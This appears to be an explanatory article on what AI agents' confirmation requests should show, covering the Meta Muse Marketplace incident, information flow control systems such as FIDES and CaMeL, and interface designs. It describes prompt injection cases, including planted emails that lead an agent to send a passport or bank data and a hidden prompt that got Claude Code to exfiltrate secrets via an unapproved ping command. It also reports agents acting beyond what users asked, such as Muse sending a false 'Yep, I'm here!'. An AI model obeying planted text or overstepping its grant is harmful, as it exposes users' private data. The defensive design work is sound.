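# What an AI agent's confirmation request should show about data sources, destinations and consequences

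## What is an agent asking when it asks for confirmation?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it search a mailbox, open files, browse the web, send messages or pay for things on a user's behalf. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many agents first ask a person to approve or reject them. This confirmation request resembles the old "Are you sure?" box, but the person answering it has less to go on, because the agent chose the action and text written by strangers may have influenced the choice.

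In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's new agent Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day a buyer he didn't know was standing outside his home at night. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that Muse had accepted the buyer's offer, given out Robb's home address and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account, although Robb was out.

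According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse checks with the person before sensitive actions such as sending an email, and a second agent, the Sentinel, must approve whatever Muse does on the internet. When a user named Robb said that Muse had shared his address with a Marketplace buyer, David Singleton of the Muse team first answered that in similar past reports Muse had followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb replied that Muse asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer had turned up, according to *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026).

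The most likely explanation appeared in October in EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), a short article with thin sourcing. Robb had given Muse the address as a pickup location and had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. That choice is a standing rule, which approves a whole class of future actions in advance, and it covered a reply template containing the address. Robb had assumed that permission to answer enquiries did not include permission for a buyer to come to his building. Singleton said Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls". If the article has the facts right, there is no contradiction, because Robb did approve something that covered more than he thought.

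None of these accounts mentions a prompt injection against Muse or rules one out. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in content an agent reads so that the agent does something its user did not ask for. In Robb's telling, the buyer got the address just by asking for it, so no attack was needed. A buyer with worse intentions could have got it the same way.

### Why the model cannot sort instructions from data

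A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which names a tool, such as "send email", and gives its arguments, such as a recipient, a body and an attachment. Ordinary software around the model, called the runtime, carries out the call and adds the result (the text of an email, a web page, "message sent") to the model's input. The model then writes the next call, and this repeats until the task is finished. The runtime is the natural place for a check because it receives every call before anything happens. It can run the call, refuse it, or hold it until a person answers.

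The problem starts with the content an agent retrieves. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reply to overnight emails. One email is from an attacker, and its text gets the model to look for bank statements in the mailbox and send them to him, even though the user hasn't opened an attachment or clicked a link.

A model can't reliably ignore instructions that its user didn't write, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, emails and web pages as one stream of tokens (words and pieces of words), and nothing in the stream itself fixes which parts count as commands. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from security researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, compares this with databases, which had a similar problem when attackers typed commands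 into web forms. The remedy there was the prepared statement, in which the programmer fixes the command beforehand and the database treats whatever the visitor types only as data. A language model has no equivalent. Developers can put markers around untrusted text, train the model to distrust it, or run a detector over it, but persistent attackers have got past all of these defences. The paper conjectures that attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model. OpenAI, which trains its models to distrust such text, also calls the problem hard and open. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, says that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data".

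Teaching the model to ignore every instruction it finds while reading would not be a solution even if it worked, because agents are useful partly for following such instructions. If a landlord's last email says "please use my new address from now on", a good assistant uses the new address. An attacker only needs to write something that looks like an instruction of this kind.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends that designers treat the model as untrusted and put the checks outside it, in software that inspects every action before it takes effect. One of the paper's case studies shows why the checks need to cover every action. An attacker hid a prompt in a code file that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was reading. The prompt made the agent collect secrets such as access keys and send them to the attacker's server inside a network lookup, using the command "ping".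 Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but ping was on its list of commands that needed no approval, so it ran without anyone being asked.

Outside checks also need a standard for what to allow, and a fixed rule is soon inadequate. Michael and Roesner imagine a product that blocks passport data from going to any website except those of recognised airlines. This rule would stop a traveller from booking through a small specialist agency, and it would still let airlines receive the passport data of someone who wants no website to have it. Which flows are right depends on the person and the occasion. The main reason to ask is that users know things about their own wishes that no developer could have written down in advance.

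### One request, three emails

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Email my landlord that I'm moving in on 1 March." The agent can read the user's mailbox and files and can send email. Three things might happen.

In the legitimate case, the agent takes the landlord's address from the user's contacts and sends the date.

In the passport case, the agent searches the mailbox for earlier correspondence and opens a message in which an attacker claims that move-in notices now require identification and go to a "tenant verification desk". The agent prepares an email to the desk's address, which the user has never seen, and attaches a scan of the user's passport.

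The bank-statement case takes longer. Some steps earlier, planted text led the agent to copy figures from the user's bank statements into a new file with the harmless name "move-in details". Now the agent attaches that file to the email. The recipient is the real landlord, at the correct address, and the message gives the correct date. (Why would an attacker bother? Perhaps the landlord planted the text, or somebody else reads his mail. It matters little to the user, whose landlord now knows their salary and savings.)

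The passport email is a local violation because a person can recognise it as wrong from the pending tool call alone, by checking the recipient and the attachment. The bank-statement email is a cumulative violation because the pending call looks fine, and a person can recognise the problem only by looking at the earlier steps that created the file.

### Two questions behind one button

Information flow control, a branch of computer security, has terms for what goes wrong here. The runtime labels data with how trusted its source is and who may receive it, and the labels stay with the data as it moves. Computing the labels is a separate problem, and a difficult one with language models. Useful work requires two kinds of exceptions to these labels. Declassification allows protected data to reach someone its label excludes. Endorsement allows data from an untrusted source to be treated as trusted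 for a stated purpose. When an agent asks a user to approve declassification, it is asking "may this private data leave?", and when it asks for endorsement, it is asking "may this text, which you didn't write, determine what happens?"

| Email | May this private data leave? | May this untrusted text decide what happens? |
|---|---|---|
| Move-in date to the landlord | Yes; the user asked for exactly this | Doesn't arise, unless the agent took the address from an email |
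| Passport scan to an unknown address | No | No; planted text chose the attachment and the recipient |
| File built from bank statements to the landlord | No; the landlord may have the date, not the finances | No; planted text caused the agent to make and attach the file |

Both injected emails raise both questions, as data theft by injection typically does, but other cases raise only one. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent researching apartments recommends a listing over better ones because of text planted in it. No private data goes anywhere, so there is nothing to declassify, but the user still gets a stranger's choice instead of their own. When the traveller sends a passport to the specialist agency, the instruction is the user's own, and the only question is whether this agency should have the document.

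The answers also affect each other. Some landlords ask for a copy of a passport, and a tenant may be content to send one. Sending the same scan to the same landlord becomes a bad idea once the tenant learns that the request came from text written by an unknown third party. A confirmation request could therefore name the data and the recipient correctly but leave out who asked for the scan, which would have changed the tenant's decision.

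Clicking "Approve" gives a single yes to both questions. Someone who reads the bank-statement email and considers only whether their landlord may have their move-in details will reasonably approve it, and will also endorse instructions they never saw. Robb's case has the same problem, though no attacker was involved. Giving a buyer the address was declassification, while letting the buyer's messages settle the price and the visit was endorsement. Choosing "Allow Always" approved both for every future buyer before any of them had written.

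### What the user has to judge

OpenAI advises users who get a confirmation request to check that the action looks right and that any information in it is appropriate to share in that context. This is good advice, but users need to know four things to follow it, and they may know none of them unless the request includes them.

One is origin, meaning which sources the data came from and what the agent did to it on the way. A record of this is called provenance. Origin is the decisive fact for the bank-statement email, because the agent chose the file name and a file name doesn't show what the file contains. Origin matters for instructions as well as data. "The recipient's address comes from an email you received yesterday from an unknown sender" would alert a user to the problem with the passport email even if they had not noticed the attachment.

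The destination is whoever will receive the data, which can include more recipients than the address line suggests. The ping command in the Claude Code case did not look like a message to anyone.

The agent is also asking whether the action fits the task. Telling a landlord a date does not require a passport, and a user who remembers their own request can see that at once. OpenAI warns against broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" because they make it easier for planted text to mislead the model. Such instructions also make it harder for the user to spot an action that doesn't belong, because nearly any action would fit them.

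The consequence is what will be true after approval, including the effects of earlier steps. For the bank-statement email, the request might say, "Your landlord will have a summary of your bank statements, and you won't be able to take it back." Robb knew that Muse had his address and was writing to buyers, but he hadn't been told that buyers who agreed on a price might come to his building without his hearing about it first. He could perhaps have worked this out from the setting and the template together, but few people would make that effort to sell a keyboard.

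### Counting good answers

It is tempting to measure people's judgement by how often they refuse. Someone who rejects every request stops every attack, and the landlord never hears about 1 March. Approvals are no better as a measure, since a person who clicks "Approve" without reading gets every legitimate email sent and the passport along with them. Two numbers are necessary:

- The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden requests that people approve.
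- The legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless requests that people approve.

Good judgement means a low unsafe approval rate and a high legitimate approval rate. Combining the two into one overall score can mislead because harmful requests are rare. If five of 100 requests are harmful (the figures are invented), a user who approves everything unread gets 95 right. A careful user who refuses four of the five harmful requests, but also wrongly refuses five harmless ones, gets 94 right. The careful user scores slightly lower on overall accuracy, even though their unsafe approval rate is 20% and the other user's is 100%.

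Comparing the two rates also shows whether people are judging requests better or are merely warier. A designer might add a red warning to every confirmation and see unsafe approvals fall from 60% to 40%. If legitimate approvals also fall from 95% to 75%, people have become more suspicious of every request but no better at telling harmful ones from harmless ones. The rarer attacks are, the more harmless requests a wary user refuses for each attack they stop. If one request in a thousand is harmful, the careful user above will refuse about 50 harmless requests, or somewhat more, for every attack they stop.

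Calculating either rate requires knowing which requests were harmful. In an experiment, the researchers know this because they assign the task. If participants have to send a date, an email with a passport in it is wrong. Outside the laboratory, the right answer depends on the user and the context, so people can disagree about it even afterwards. Meta found no breach of its controls, which would make Robb's "Allow Always" a legitimate approval, but Robb would presumably count it as an unsafe one.

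## What can the system know about where data came from and where it is going?

A confirmation can tell a user that "move-in details" holds figures from their bank statements only if something tracked those figures as the agent copied them. The agent's own answer isn't reliable enough, because the text that got it to make the file could also get it to misdescribe the file. The runtime has to do the tracking, and many designs use the labels of information flow control for it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an undated article for developers, describes a runtime that labels data on entry, carries the labels along whenever the agent combines data, and checks them before each tool call.

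### Labelling and combining

Both parts of a label, the permitted readers and the level of trust, depend on where the data came from, regardless of what the text contains. In Microsoft's examples, an email's permitted readers are the people who sent and received it. Emails count as untrusted because anyone can send one, while the user's own request counts as trusted. Microsoft and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, have also extended the software through which agents read GitHub to label material from public repositories "public" and "untrusted", and material from private ones "private" and "trusted".

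The system can label text without inspecting it for signs of an attack, so an attacker can't get a better label by writing more persuasively. But ignoring the content also makes the labels crude. An email from the user's mother is labeled untrusted, and a file in a private repository is labeled trusted even if a colleague pasted a stranger's text into it.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who could read both may read the result, and the result is only as trustworthy as its less trusted part. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write the rule like this:

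(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

Each label lists the people who may read the data and gives its level of trust. When data from two sources is combined, only people who may read both sources may read the result. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of the two. Combining data can leave a label unchanged or make it stricter, but never looser.

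*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a system called FIDES, also describes a variant in which the trust part of the label lists everyone who could have written the data. Combining two documents merges their lists. This variant would suit a confirmation better, because users could see from the names whom to be suspicious of, which they can't from the word "untrusted".

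### Computing the labels for the landlord's email

When the agent calls a tool, the runtime compares the labels with a policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) builds on FIDES and uses two conditions. "Trusted action" holds if no untrusted data could have influenced the decision to make the call. "Permitted flow" holds if every recipient may already read the data. A call that sends data out must meet at least one condition. This lets users share their own secrets, provided that no untrusted data could have influenced the agent's decision to send them.

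Take the bank-statement email, and suppose that the landlord planted the text himself, in an email to the user.

| Data | Permitted readers | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | everyone | trusted |
| The landlord's email, with the planted text | user, landlord | untrusted |
| The bank statements | user, bank | trusted |
| "Move-in details", which the agent wrote after reading all of these | user | untrusted |

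The user is the only person who may read all three sources, and a single untrusted source makes the file untrusted. When the agent tries to send the file, the trusted action check fails because of the planted text, and the permitted flow check fails because the landlord is not a permitted reader. The runtime can subtract the permitted readers from the recipients, which leaves the landlord, then hold the call and ask the user whether the landlord should gain access. The innocent file name makes no difference, because the label is attached to the file and the agent can't remove it by renaming the file.

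The passport email fails in the same way. Only the user may read the scan, the attacker's email is untrusted, and sending the scan would give the "tenant verification desk" access to it. In the legitimate case, the agent combines the user's request with an address from their contacts, which are private but trusted. Permitted flow fails here too, because the landlord isn't a permitted reader of the contacts. But trusted action holds, so the agent sends the email without asking the user to confirm.

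In Costa and colleagues' basic design, a failed check aborts the call and nobody gets a question. Microsoft's article contains a sample policy that does ask, for messages to a channel in the chat program Teams. It looks up the channel's members, subtracts those who may already read the message, and names the rest in a warning that sending would "declassify" it to them. (The names are user ID numbers, so some work remains.)

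All this depends on storing labels with the data. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that saves an invoice on Monday, including an account number that an attacker supplied. On Tuesday the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent saved the invoice without its label, the account number now looks like part of the user's own records. SPA therefore stores each result with its label. Without such a precaution, a tool that labels every local file "trusted" would erase the record of where "move-in details" came from as soon as the user started a new session.

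The runtime also needs information about what a tool will do before the tool runs. Kravchenko and colleagues tested a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company in a single call. A runtime that checks only what the agent has read so far allows the call and detects the confidential data afterwards. APPA avoids this by checking the recipients only after it has added the label the tool is expected to produce. The runtime can identify a recipient's address or the members of a list, but not who else reads the mail sent to them.

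### CaMeL tracks values and FIDES labels the context

The computation above gave one label to everything the agent had read. A runtime can be more precise if it can track which data went into which argument of a call. The main question is how to do that when a language model reads the data and writes the arguments.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes one answer, CaMeL, which develops the programmer Simon Willison's earlier suggestion of splitting an agent into two models. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison praised the paper after years of "alarmingly little progress".

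Girrens and Wang describe a system in which one model receives only the trusted request and turns it into a program. A second, quarantined model reads emails and web pages but can't call tools or change the program. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, gives the example of a calendar event whose permitted readers are the user and the people invited.

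For the landlord request, the program might have two lines, one that looks up the landlord's address and one that sends the date to it. Neither the passport nor the bank statements appear in the program, so no email can add them. An attacker can still try to supply a false value. If the contacts have no entry for the landlord and the program has to look for his address in the mailbox, the quarantined model may return the address of the "verification desk". The program will then send the right date to the wrong person. But the address is tagged as coming from an email, and the policy for sending email can require a recipient from a trusted source. *AgentCap* (2026) uses a similar check that permits a payment the user requested but rejects a recipient that came from a document the agent read.

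The configuration determines what happens when the check fails. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL by default rejects calls whose arguments contain untrusted data. The paper proposes asking the user in the riskier cases. *PolicySniff* (2026) notes that CaMeL can require confirmation when a flow violates its policy. The runtime could then show the user where each argument came from: "The date comes from your request. The recipient's address comes from an email you received yesterday."

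The drawback is that the program must be written before the agent has read anything, so a request like "Do whatever my landlord asks for in his last email" can't be turned into a fixed list of steps. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) cites a benchmark of open-ended tasks, none of which CaMeL completed.

In FIDES, as in most agents, the model alternates between reading and planning. The runtime keeps one label for the planner's context, which is everything the planning model has received so far, and whatever the model writes inherits that label. To keep the label from becoming too strict too soon, FIDES stores untrusted or confidential results in variables. The planner receives only a variable's name and can pass the contents on unread, with their own label. It can also have an isolated model answer a question about them. If it opens the variable instead, its context takes on the contents'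 label.

FIDES asks the user to confirm a call when the label on the context or on an argument fails the policy, if the developer has chosen confirmation over blocking. For data that stayed in a variable, the runtime can identify the source about as precisely as CaMeL can. For anything the planner wrote after opening variables, the runtime can list what the planner had read by then, but it can't identify which item mattered. FIDES can attempt more tasks than CaMeL, but it will sometimes have only a list of possible sources to show the user, whereas CaMeL can show an origin for each argument.

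Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. FIDES is still experimental, and it blocks violations unless the developer turns on approvals. With approvals on, the user sees the name of the tool and the label that caused the block. For the bank-statement email, that would be roughly "send email" and "private". The user would see the same two items for a passport that they wanted to send. Microsoft acknowledges in its documentation that approvals are "coarse". Its article on information flow suggests that dialogs could instead show where the untrusted data came from and who would gain access. With reader lists like those in the table above, the runtime has already computed who would gain access by the time it asks for approval.

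### Tracing a single argument

Agent-Sentry also records the provenance of each tool-call argument, but it can be added to an ordinary agent without changing how the agent plans. It stores the argument's value, the value's sources (the user's prompt, earlier tool calls or both), and whether the agent copied, derived or invented the value. The records form a graph that leads from the user's prompt through the tool calls.

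Two measures summarise the graph. One of them, the source function, lists the tools that supplied an argument, and adds "user prompt" if the user did. For the passport email, it would give "read emails" for the recipient, "read file" for the attachment and "user prompt" for the date. A user who saw these entries would have a good chance of noticing that a stranger had chosen the recipient.

The untrusted hop depth counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row lie behind a value:

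- If the value came from the user or from a trusted tool, the depth is 0.
- If it came from an untrusted retrieval, the depth is 1 plus the greatest depth among that retrieval's own arguments.

If the user's request supplied the search term, an address that the agent finds in an email has depth 1. If the email contains only a link and the address is on the linked page, the depth is 2. Sequeira and Iqbal treat a depth of 2 or more as characteristic of a laundered injection. However, a booking reference found by following a link in an airline's email also has depth 2, and their system uses depth as only one of 17 features when it classifies a call.

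Both measures would miss the original sources of the attachment in the bank-statement email. The attachment's immediate source is the agent's own call to create a file, so the source function would return "create file". The depth would be 0 because creating a file is not an untrusted retrieval. The statements and the planted text are further back in the graph, if the agent reported them at all. To produce a confirmation that exposes cumulative violations, the system has to follow the graph back to the original sources.

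Provenance that the agent reports itself may be wrong. Agent-Sentry gets its provenance by adding fields to every tool call and telling the model to fill them in. Because Sequeira and Iqbal don't fully trust the answers, the system also searches the raw text of earlier untrusted results for each value. This search finds an address that appears word for word in an email even if the model attributes it to the user, but it wouldn't find a salary that the model had rounded or added up from several payments. *Kairos* (2026), a monitor with access only to what an agent reads and sends out, has a similar weakness, since it assumes that a hijacked agent doesn't deliberately disguise the values it passes on.

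On two benchmarks, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed about 95% of harmless runs. Those figures measure its decisions to allow or block, which it makes without asking anyone. They don't measure how often an individual source entry is correct, which would matter to someone reading the entry on a screen. The runtime can check an entry such as "This address appears in yesterday's email", but "The agent took this figure from your request" is only the agent's claim until the runtime finds the figure in the request.

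### What an endorsement may change

Sometimes the untrusted source is right. If the landlord really has a new email address, the user will want to endorse it.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, work out what such a step may do. They define a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, in which every value carries a label, and give a computer-checked proof of its security properties. Its "endorse" operation changes the trust part of a label but not the confidentiality part. For example, endorsing "move-in details" changes its label from (user only, untrusted) to (user only, trusted), so the landlord is still not a permitted reader. Garby and colleagues prove that neither endorsement nor an attacker's choice of untrusted input can weaken the language's protection of secrets.

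They also show how to limit what an endorsement lets through. In their example, a quarantined model sorts an incoming email into one of a fixed set of categories, and the program endorses only the category rather than the whole email. An attacker who controls the email can influence which category the model chooses, but can't insert their own text. With n categories, the attacker controls at most log₂ n bits, or three bits for eight categories.

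Endorsing more at once saves questions. Kolluri and colleagues imagine an email with a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. The agent needs ten approvals if it opens the email without endorsement, but only one if it asks the person to endorse the email. Their agent, Prudentia, can choose either approach, and this ability, together with other changes, cut the number of human interventions on the AgentDojo benchmark by a factor of up to 1.9. The count assumes that the person approves every harmless action that fails a check, and it doesn't measure whether people endorse the right emails.

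A mistaken endorsement can expose private data. Kolluri and colleagues' policy allows a call to send private data whenever trusted action holds. If the user endorses the landlord's email before the agent reads it, the planted text becomes trusted, and so does the file the agent makes from it. The agent can then send the bank figures without asking again. The label still lists the user as the only permitted reader, but the policy no longer enforces that limit. The email was genuine, and the user may have meant to confirm only that.

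Costa and colleagues discuss a stricter policy that would require both conditions for sending, so that an endorsement alone could never release private data. Under the simple computation above, this policy would also trigger a question about the harmless email, because the agent has looked at the user's contacts. APPA instead limits each approval to one exact call and leaves labels unchanged, so sending the same file again requires a new decision. Kolluri and colleagues likewise left out a general permission to declassify data, reasoning that whether private information may leave depends too much on the situation.

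### Where the facts run out

A language model draws on everything in its context at once, and the runtime can't trace which parts influenced a given sentence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating these flows as an open research challenge. The safe assumption is that every output depends on every input, but labels are then soon applied too broadly. In Microsoft's version of FIDES, one untrusted text makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it.

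Suppose the agent opens ten emails to find the landlord's address and then writes "I'm moving in on 1 March". If only the user received all ten, the message gets the label (user only, untrusted), which is also the label on the email with the bank statements. A confirmation based on the label alone would show the same warning for both, so users couldn't tell from it which one to refuse. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a reply that a model computes from private notes. The reply counts as private whatever it contains, so the monitor blocks it even when there is no attack.

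In experiments, such checks caused many legitimate tasks to fail. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with the model GPT-5.2 on banking tasks without attacks. It completed 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. Girrens and Wang's system completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks without information flow control and 29% with it, mainly because ordinary tasks use data from outside sources in actions that require trusted data. If a system asked the user instead of blocking the action, many of these failures would presumably become questions about harmless actions.

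Designers have several ways to keep labels narrower. FIDES can restrict an isolated model to answering yes or no, so that untrusted text contributes only one bit. Costa and colleagues also point to a method that identifies which messages influenced an answer and regenerates it from those alone. APPA can send a temporary copy of the agent to read a web page and accept only a few fields from it, such as a number and a choice from a fixed list. An attacker can still make the copy return a false number, but can't use it to pass on instructions.

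Labels can also miss leaks. Garby and colleagues found one in CaMeL. In a simplified version, a program sets a note called "rich" to "yes", then changes it to "no" if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never happens, so the tracker never marks the note as secret, but anyone who sees "yes" can infer that the balance is high. FIDES doesn't track what an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order. The wording "this email reveals nothing private" is therefore too strong for a prompt, even if every check has passed.

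A more ordinary problem is that many external tools supply no labels. Microsoft's version of FIDES treats their output as untrusted but public by default. The documentation describes this as failing closed, which is correct for trust, but for confidentiality the default fails open. If an unlabelled tool returns a passport scan, the scan counts as public, and a check that looks only at confidentiality will let it be sent anywhere. Microsoft's article suggests that the runtime could label results as private when they come from tools that require a login.

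APPA's labels record what the runtime has established and list unresolved sources separately. When the agent combines data, the established parts follow the usual rule and the lists of unresolved sources merge. The agent can keep using this data until a check needs the missing information, for example whether the landlord may read a file. The runtime then looks for an approved procedure that can supply a label within a limit fixed beforehand, which prevents a classifier that is too lenient from labeling everything safe. If there is no such procedure, the check fails and reports the value as "unestablished".

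A confirmation could include this information in plain language. If the agent had made "move-in details" with an unlabelled document converter, the prompt might read: "The agent read your bank statements before it made this file, and the file may contain information from them. It also contains output from a converter whose sources we don't know." The first sentence uses "may" because the runtime has a record of what the agent had read, but not of what it used. Without the second sentence, the user might take the missing source information to mean that there was nothing to worry about.

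## What can a confirmation show, and what do current products show?

When the runtime holds an email for approval, it may be able to list the recipients, the attachment's sources, and the facts it couldn't establish. Users won't read all of this before every email, so a designer has to choose what to show. Privacy theory, which predates AI agents, provides a checklist for making that choice.

### The parts of an information flow

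In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum tries to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where people are already in plain view. She argues that information should move only in ways that suit the context it belongs to. For example, a patient expects a doctor to share a diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary*, a guide to the theory, divides an information flow into five parts: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the "transmission principle". The transmission principle is the terms on which the sender shares the information, for example in confidence or because a law requires it.

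The three landlord emails have the same sender, the user, although the agent wrote them. Only the passport email has a different recipient. The bank-statement email and the harmless one both go to the landlord, but they differ in the type of information, since only the first contains a salary. The subject is easy to overlook, because a bank statement also shows whom the user pays, and a flatmate or a therapist on that list has an interest in where it goes. In the passport email, the attacker invents terms by claiming that move-in notices now require identification.

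*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expresses part of the theory in formal logic. Its norms can also depend on what people did before the flow and what they do afterwards. Judging the bank-statement email requires such a norm, because the problem with the attachment is how the agent made it.

The checklist has gaps when an agent does the sending. It covers information, so it is little help with a purchase or a deletion. It also leaves out whose idea the flow was, which is a large part of what the user has to judge. Participants in a 2026 symposium discussed how agents complicate the roles of sender and receiver, according to a report on privaci.info. The landlord gets an email in the tenant's name that the tenant may never have read. Unless the model runs on the user's own device, the company that operates it has already received the bank statements before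 any confirmation appears. Only one of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed accounts for that recipient.

### Four prompts for three emails

Suppose a designer builds the confirmation in four stages. Each row of the table shows only what that stage adds, so the confirmation at the fourth stage contains all four rows.

| What the prompt adds | Move-in date | Passport | Bank statements |
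|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Action | "Send an email?" | "Send an email?" | "Send an email?" |
| 2. Destination and attachment | "To your landlord, who is in your contacts. No attachment." | "To 'tenant verification desk', whom you have never written to. Attachment: passport scan." | "To your landlord, who is in your contacts. Attachment: move-in details." |
| 3. Request and sources | "You asked: 'Email my landlord that I'm moving in on 1 March.' The date comes from your request." | The same request, then: "The recipient's address comes from an email you received yesterday from an unknown sender." | The same request, then: "The agent read your bank statements and an email before it made the attachment." |
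| 4. Consequence | "Your landlord will know when you are moving in." | "Someone you don't know will have a copy of your passport. You can't take it back." | "Your landlord may learn details of your finances. You can't take them back." |

The first prompt is identical for all three emails, so a user can stop the attacks only by refusing everything. The second lets the user spot the attack in the passport email, probably from the recipient alone. In the bank-statement email, the recipient would reassure the user, because the landlord is the right person at the right address.

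*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local from cumulative violations and concludes that highlighting the destination is enough for local violations but not for cumulative ones. This seems right about cumulative violations, but it overstates how much highlighting the destination helps with local ones. If the planted text had told the agent to send the passport to the landlord's real address, the violation would still be local, but a user would have to spot it from the attachment.

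Their main example is a business version of the bank-statement email. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called "report" and ask to send it to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable.

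In both examples, a user who opened the attachment would see the salary or the invoice rows. A preview can therefore expose some cumulative violations without any history, provided the content looks wrong. But if the agent had instead written "I could pay up to 1,900 a month" in the email to the landlord, it would look like an ordinary remark from a tenant. The user could tell that the agent had worked out the figure from the bank statements only if the confirmation showed its source.

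The third prompt provides that source, but the user still has to connect the agent's reading of the statements with the file the landlord will get. The fourth prompt makes that connection. Hossain and colleagues built an interface much like it, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original instruction word for word at the top, followed by the file's history and the exact transfer that is waiting, both taken from the runtime's records rather than the agent's account. Directly above the buttons, a statement beginning "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" describes the effect without calling it a violation, and the user can open the recorded events that support it. In a first experiment, people approved fewer harmful requests with this interface than with a plain log of the same facts, though the difference was uncertain.

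### What each fact adds, and how it can mislead

Showing the destination takes one line and prevents the agent from sending something to the wrong person. But the destination's name often doesn't tell the user who will be able to read the data. A programming agent shares code by "pushing" it to a repository, and the command can look much the same whether the repository is private or public. Similarly, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a link can start on a trusted site that immediately forwards the visitor somewhere else. A familiar name can also reassure people too much, because the landlord's name would still be correct if somebody had taken over his mailbox.

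Showing the exact content matters most when the agent writes in the user's name. Muse told Robb's buyer "Yep, I'm here!" while Robb was out, and Robb would have caught the error if he had seen the message first. Contracts and spreadsheets are harder to check than a single sentence, so designers shorten them, and may cut the harmful part.

Content can also be sent in a link's address, where few people look for it. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT where to buy a car nearby. ChatGPT may offer a link whose address ends in "London" because it has information that the user lives there, and opening the link passes this on to the car site. The user probably doesn't mind in this case, but an attacker can use the same method to collect an email address or the title of a private document.

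The data's source is the most useful fact against cumulative violations and the hardest to keep short. A complete list of what the agent had read might contain ten emails, nine of them irrelevant. Showing only the most sensitive or least trusted source would save space, but the user would then depend on the runtime's ranking. Wording can also be accurate but misleading. "From your files" is true of "move-in details" because the agent saved it there a few steps earlier, but a useful line would have to name the bank statements.

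Repeating the user's request adds little reading effort because users recognise their own words. It helps them notice when the agent does more than they asked. One software practitioner whom Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which the permission allowed but the practitioner hadn't requested.

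Quoting the user's request helps most when the request contains a limit. With "summary totals only" quoted, the user in the invoice case can decide as soon as they know what is in the file. The tenant set no such limit, presumably because they didn't realize their bank statements could be involved. If the tenant's request had been "sort out my move", quoting it might even help the attacker, because an identity check sounds like part of a move.

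A consequence statement saves the user the most work, and it is the line most likely to be the only one they read. Hossain and colleagues link theirs to the recorded events because people tend to rely too much on summaries they can't check. The statement's accuracy also depends on the software that computes it. In tests, Hossain and colleagues' monitor missed about one in ten violations, and a missed violation never appears on the screen.

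The consequences of an action depend partly on whether the user can undo it. Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, reviewed eleven agents, interviewed practitioners and listed design considerations, including indicators of risk, the level of impact, and a way to return to an earlier step. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the user can reverse an action and how, with stronger warnings if they can't. This makes sense for deletion, where a user with a backup can restore what was lost. Undoing a disclosure helps much less. A user can withdraw access to a shared document, but people who have read it still know what was in it, so an "undo" button on that prompt would make approval look safer than it is.

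The user's answer may also have consequences beyond the pending action, as Robb discovered with "Allow Always". Such a button should come with a description of everything it covers. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system called ConLeash, whose prompts let people choose the limits of a permission instead of only accepting or refusing it. The 16 participants rated it higher than the baseline for informed consent (a median of 5 against 4) and were more confident about what they had permitted. These ratings measure how informed people felt, and people can be confident without knowing everything they have permitted, as Robb presumably was.

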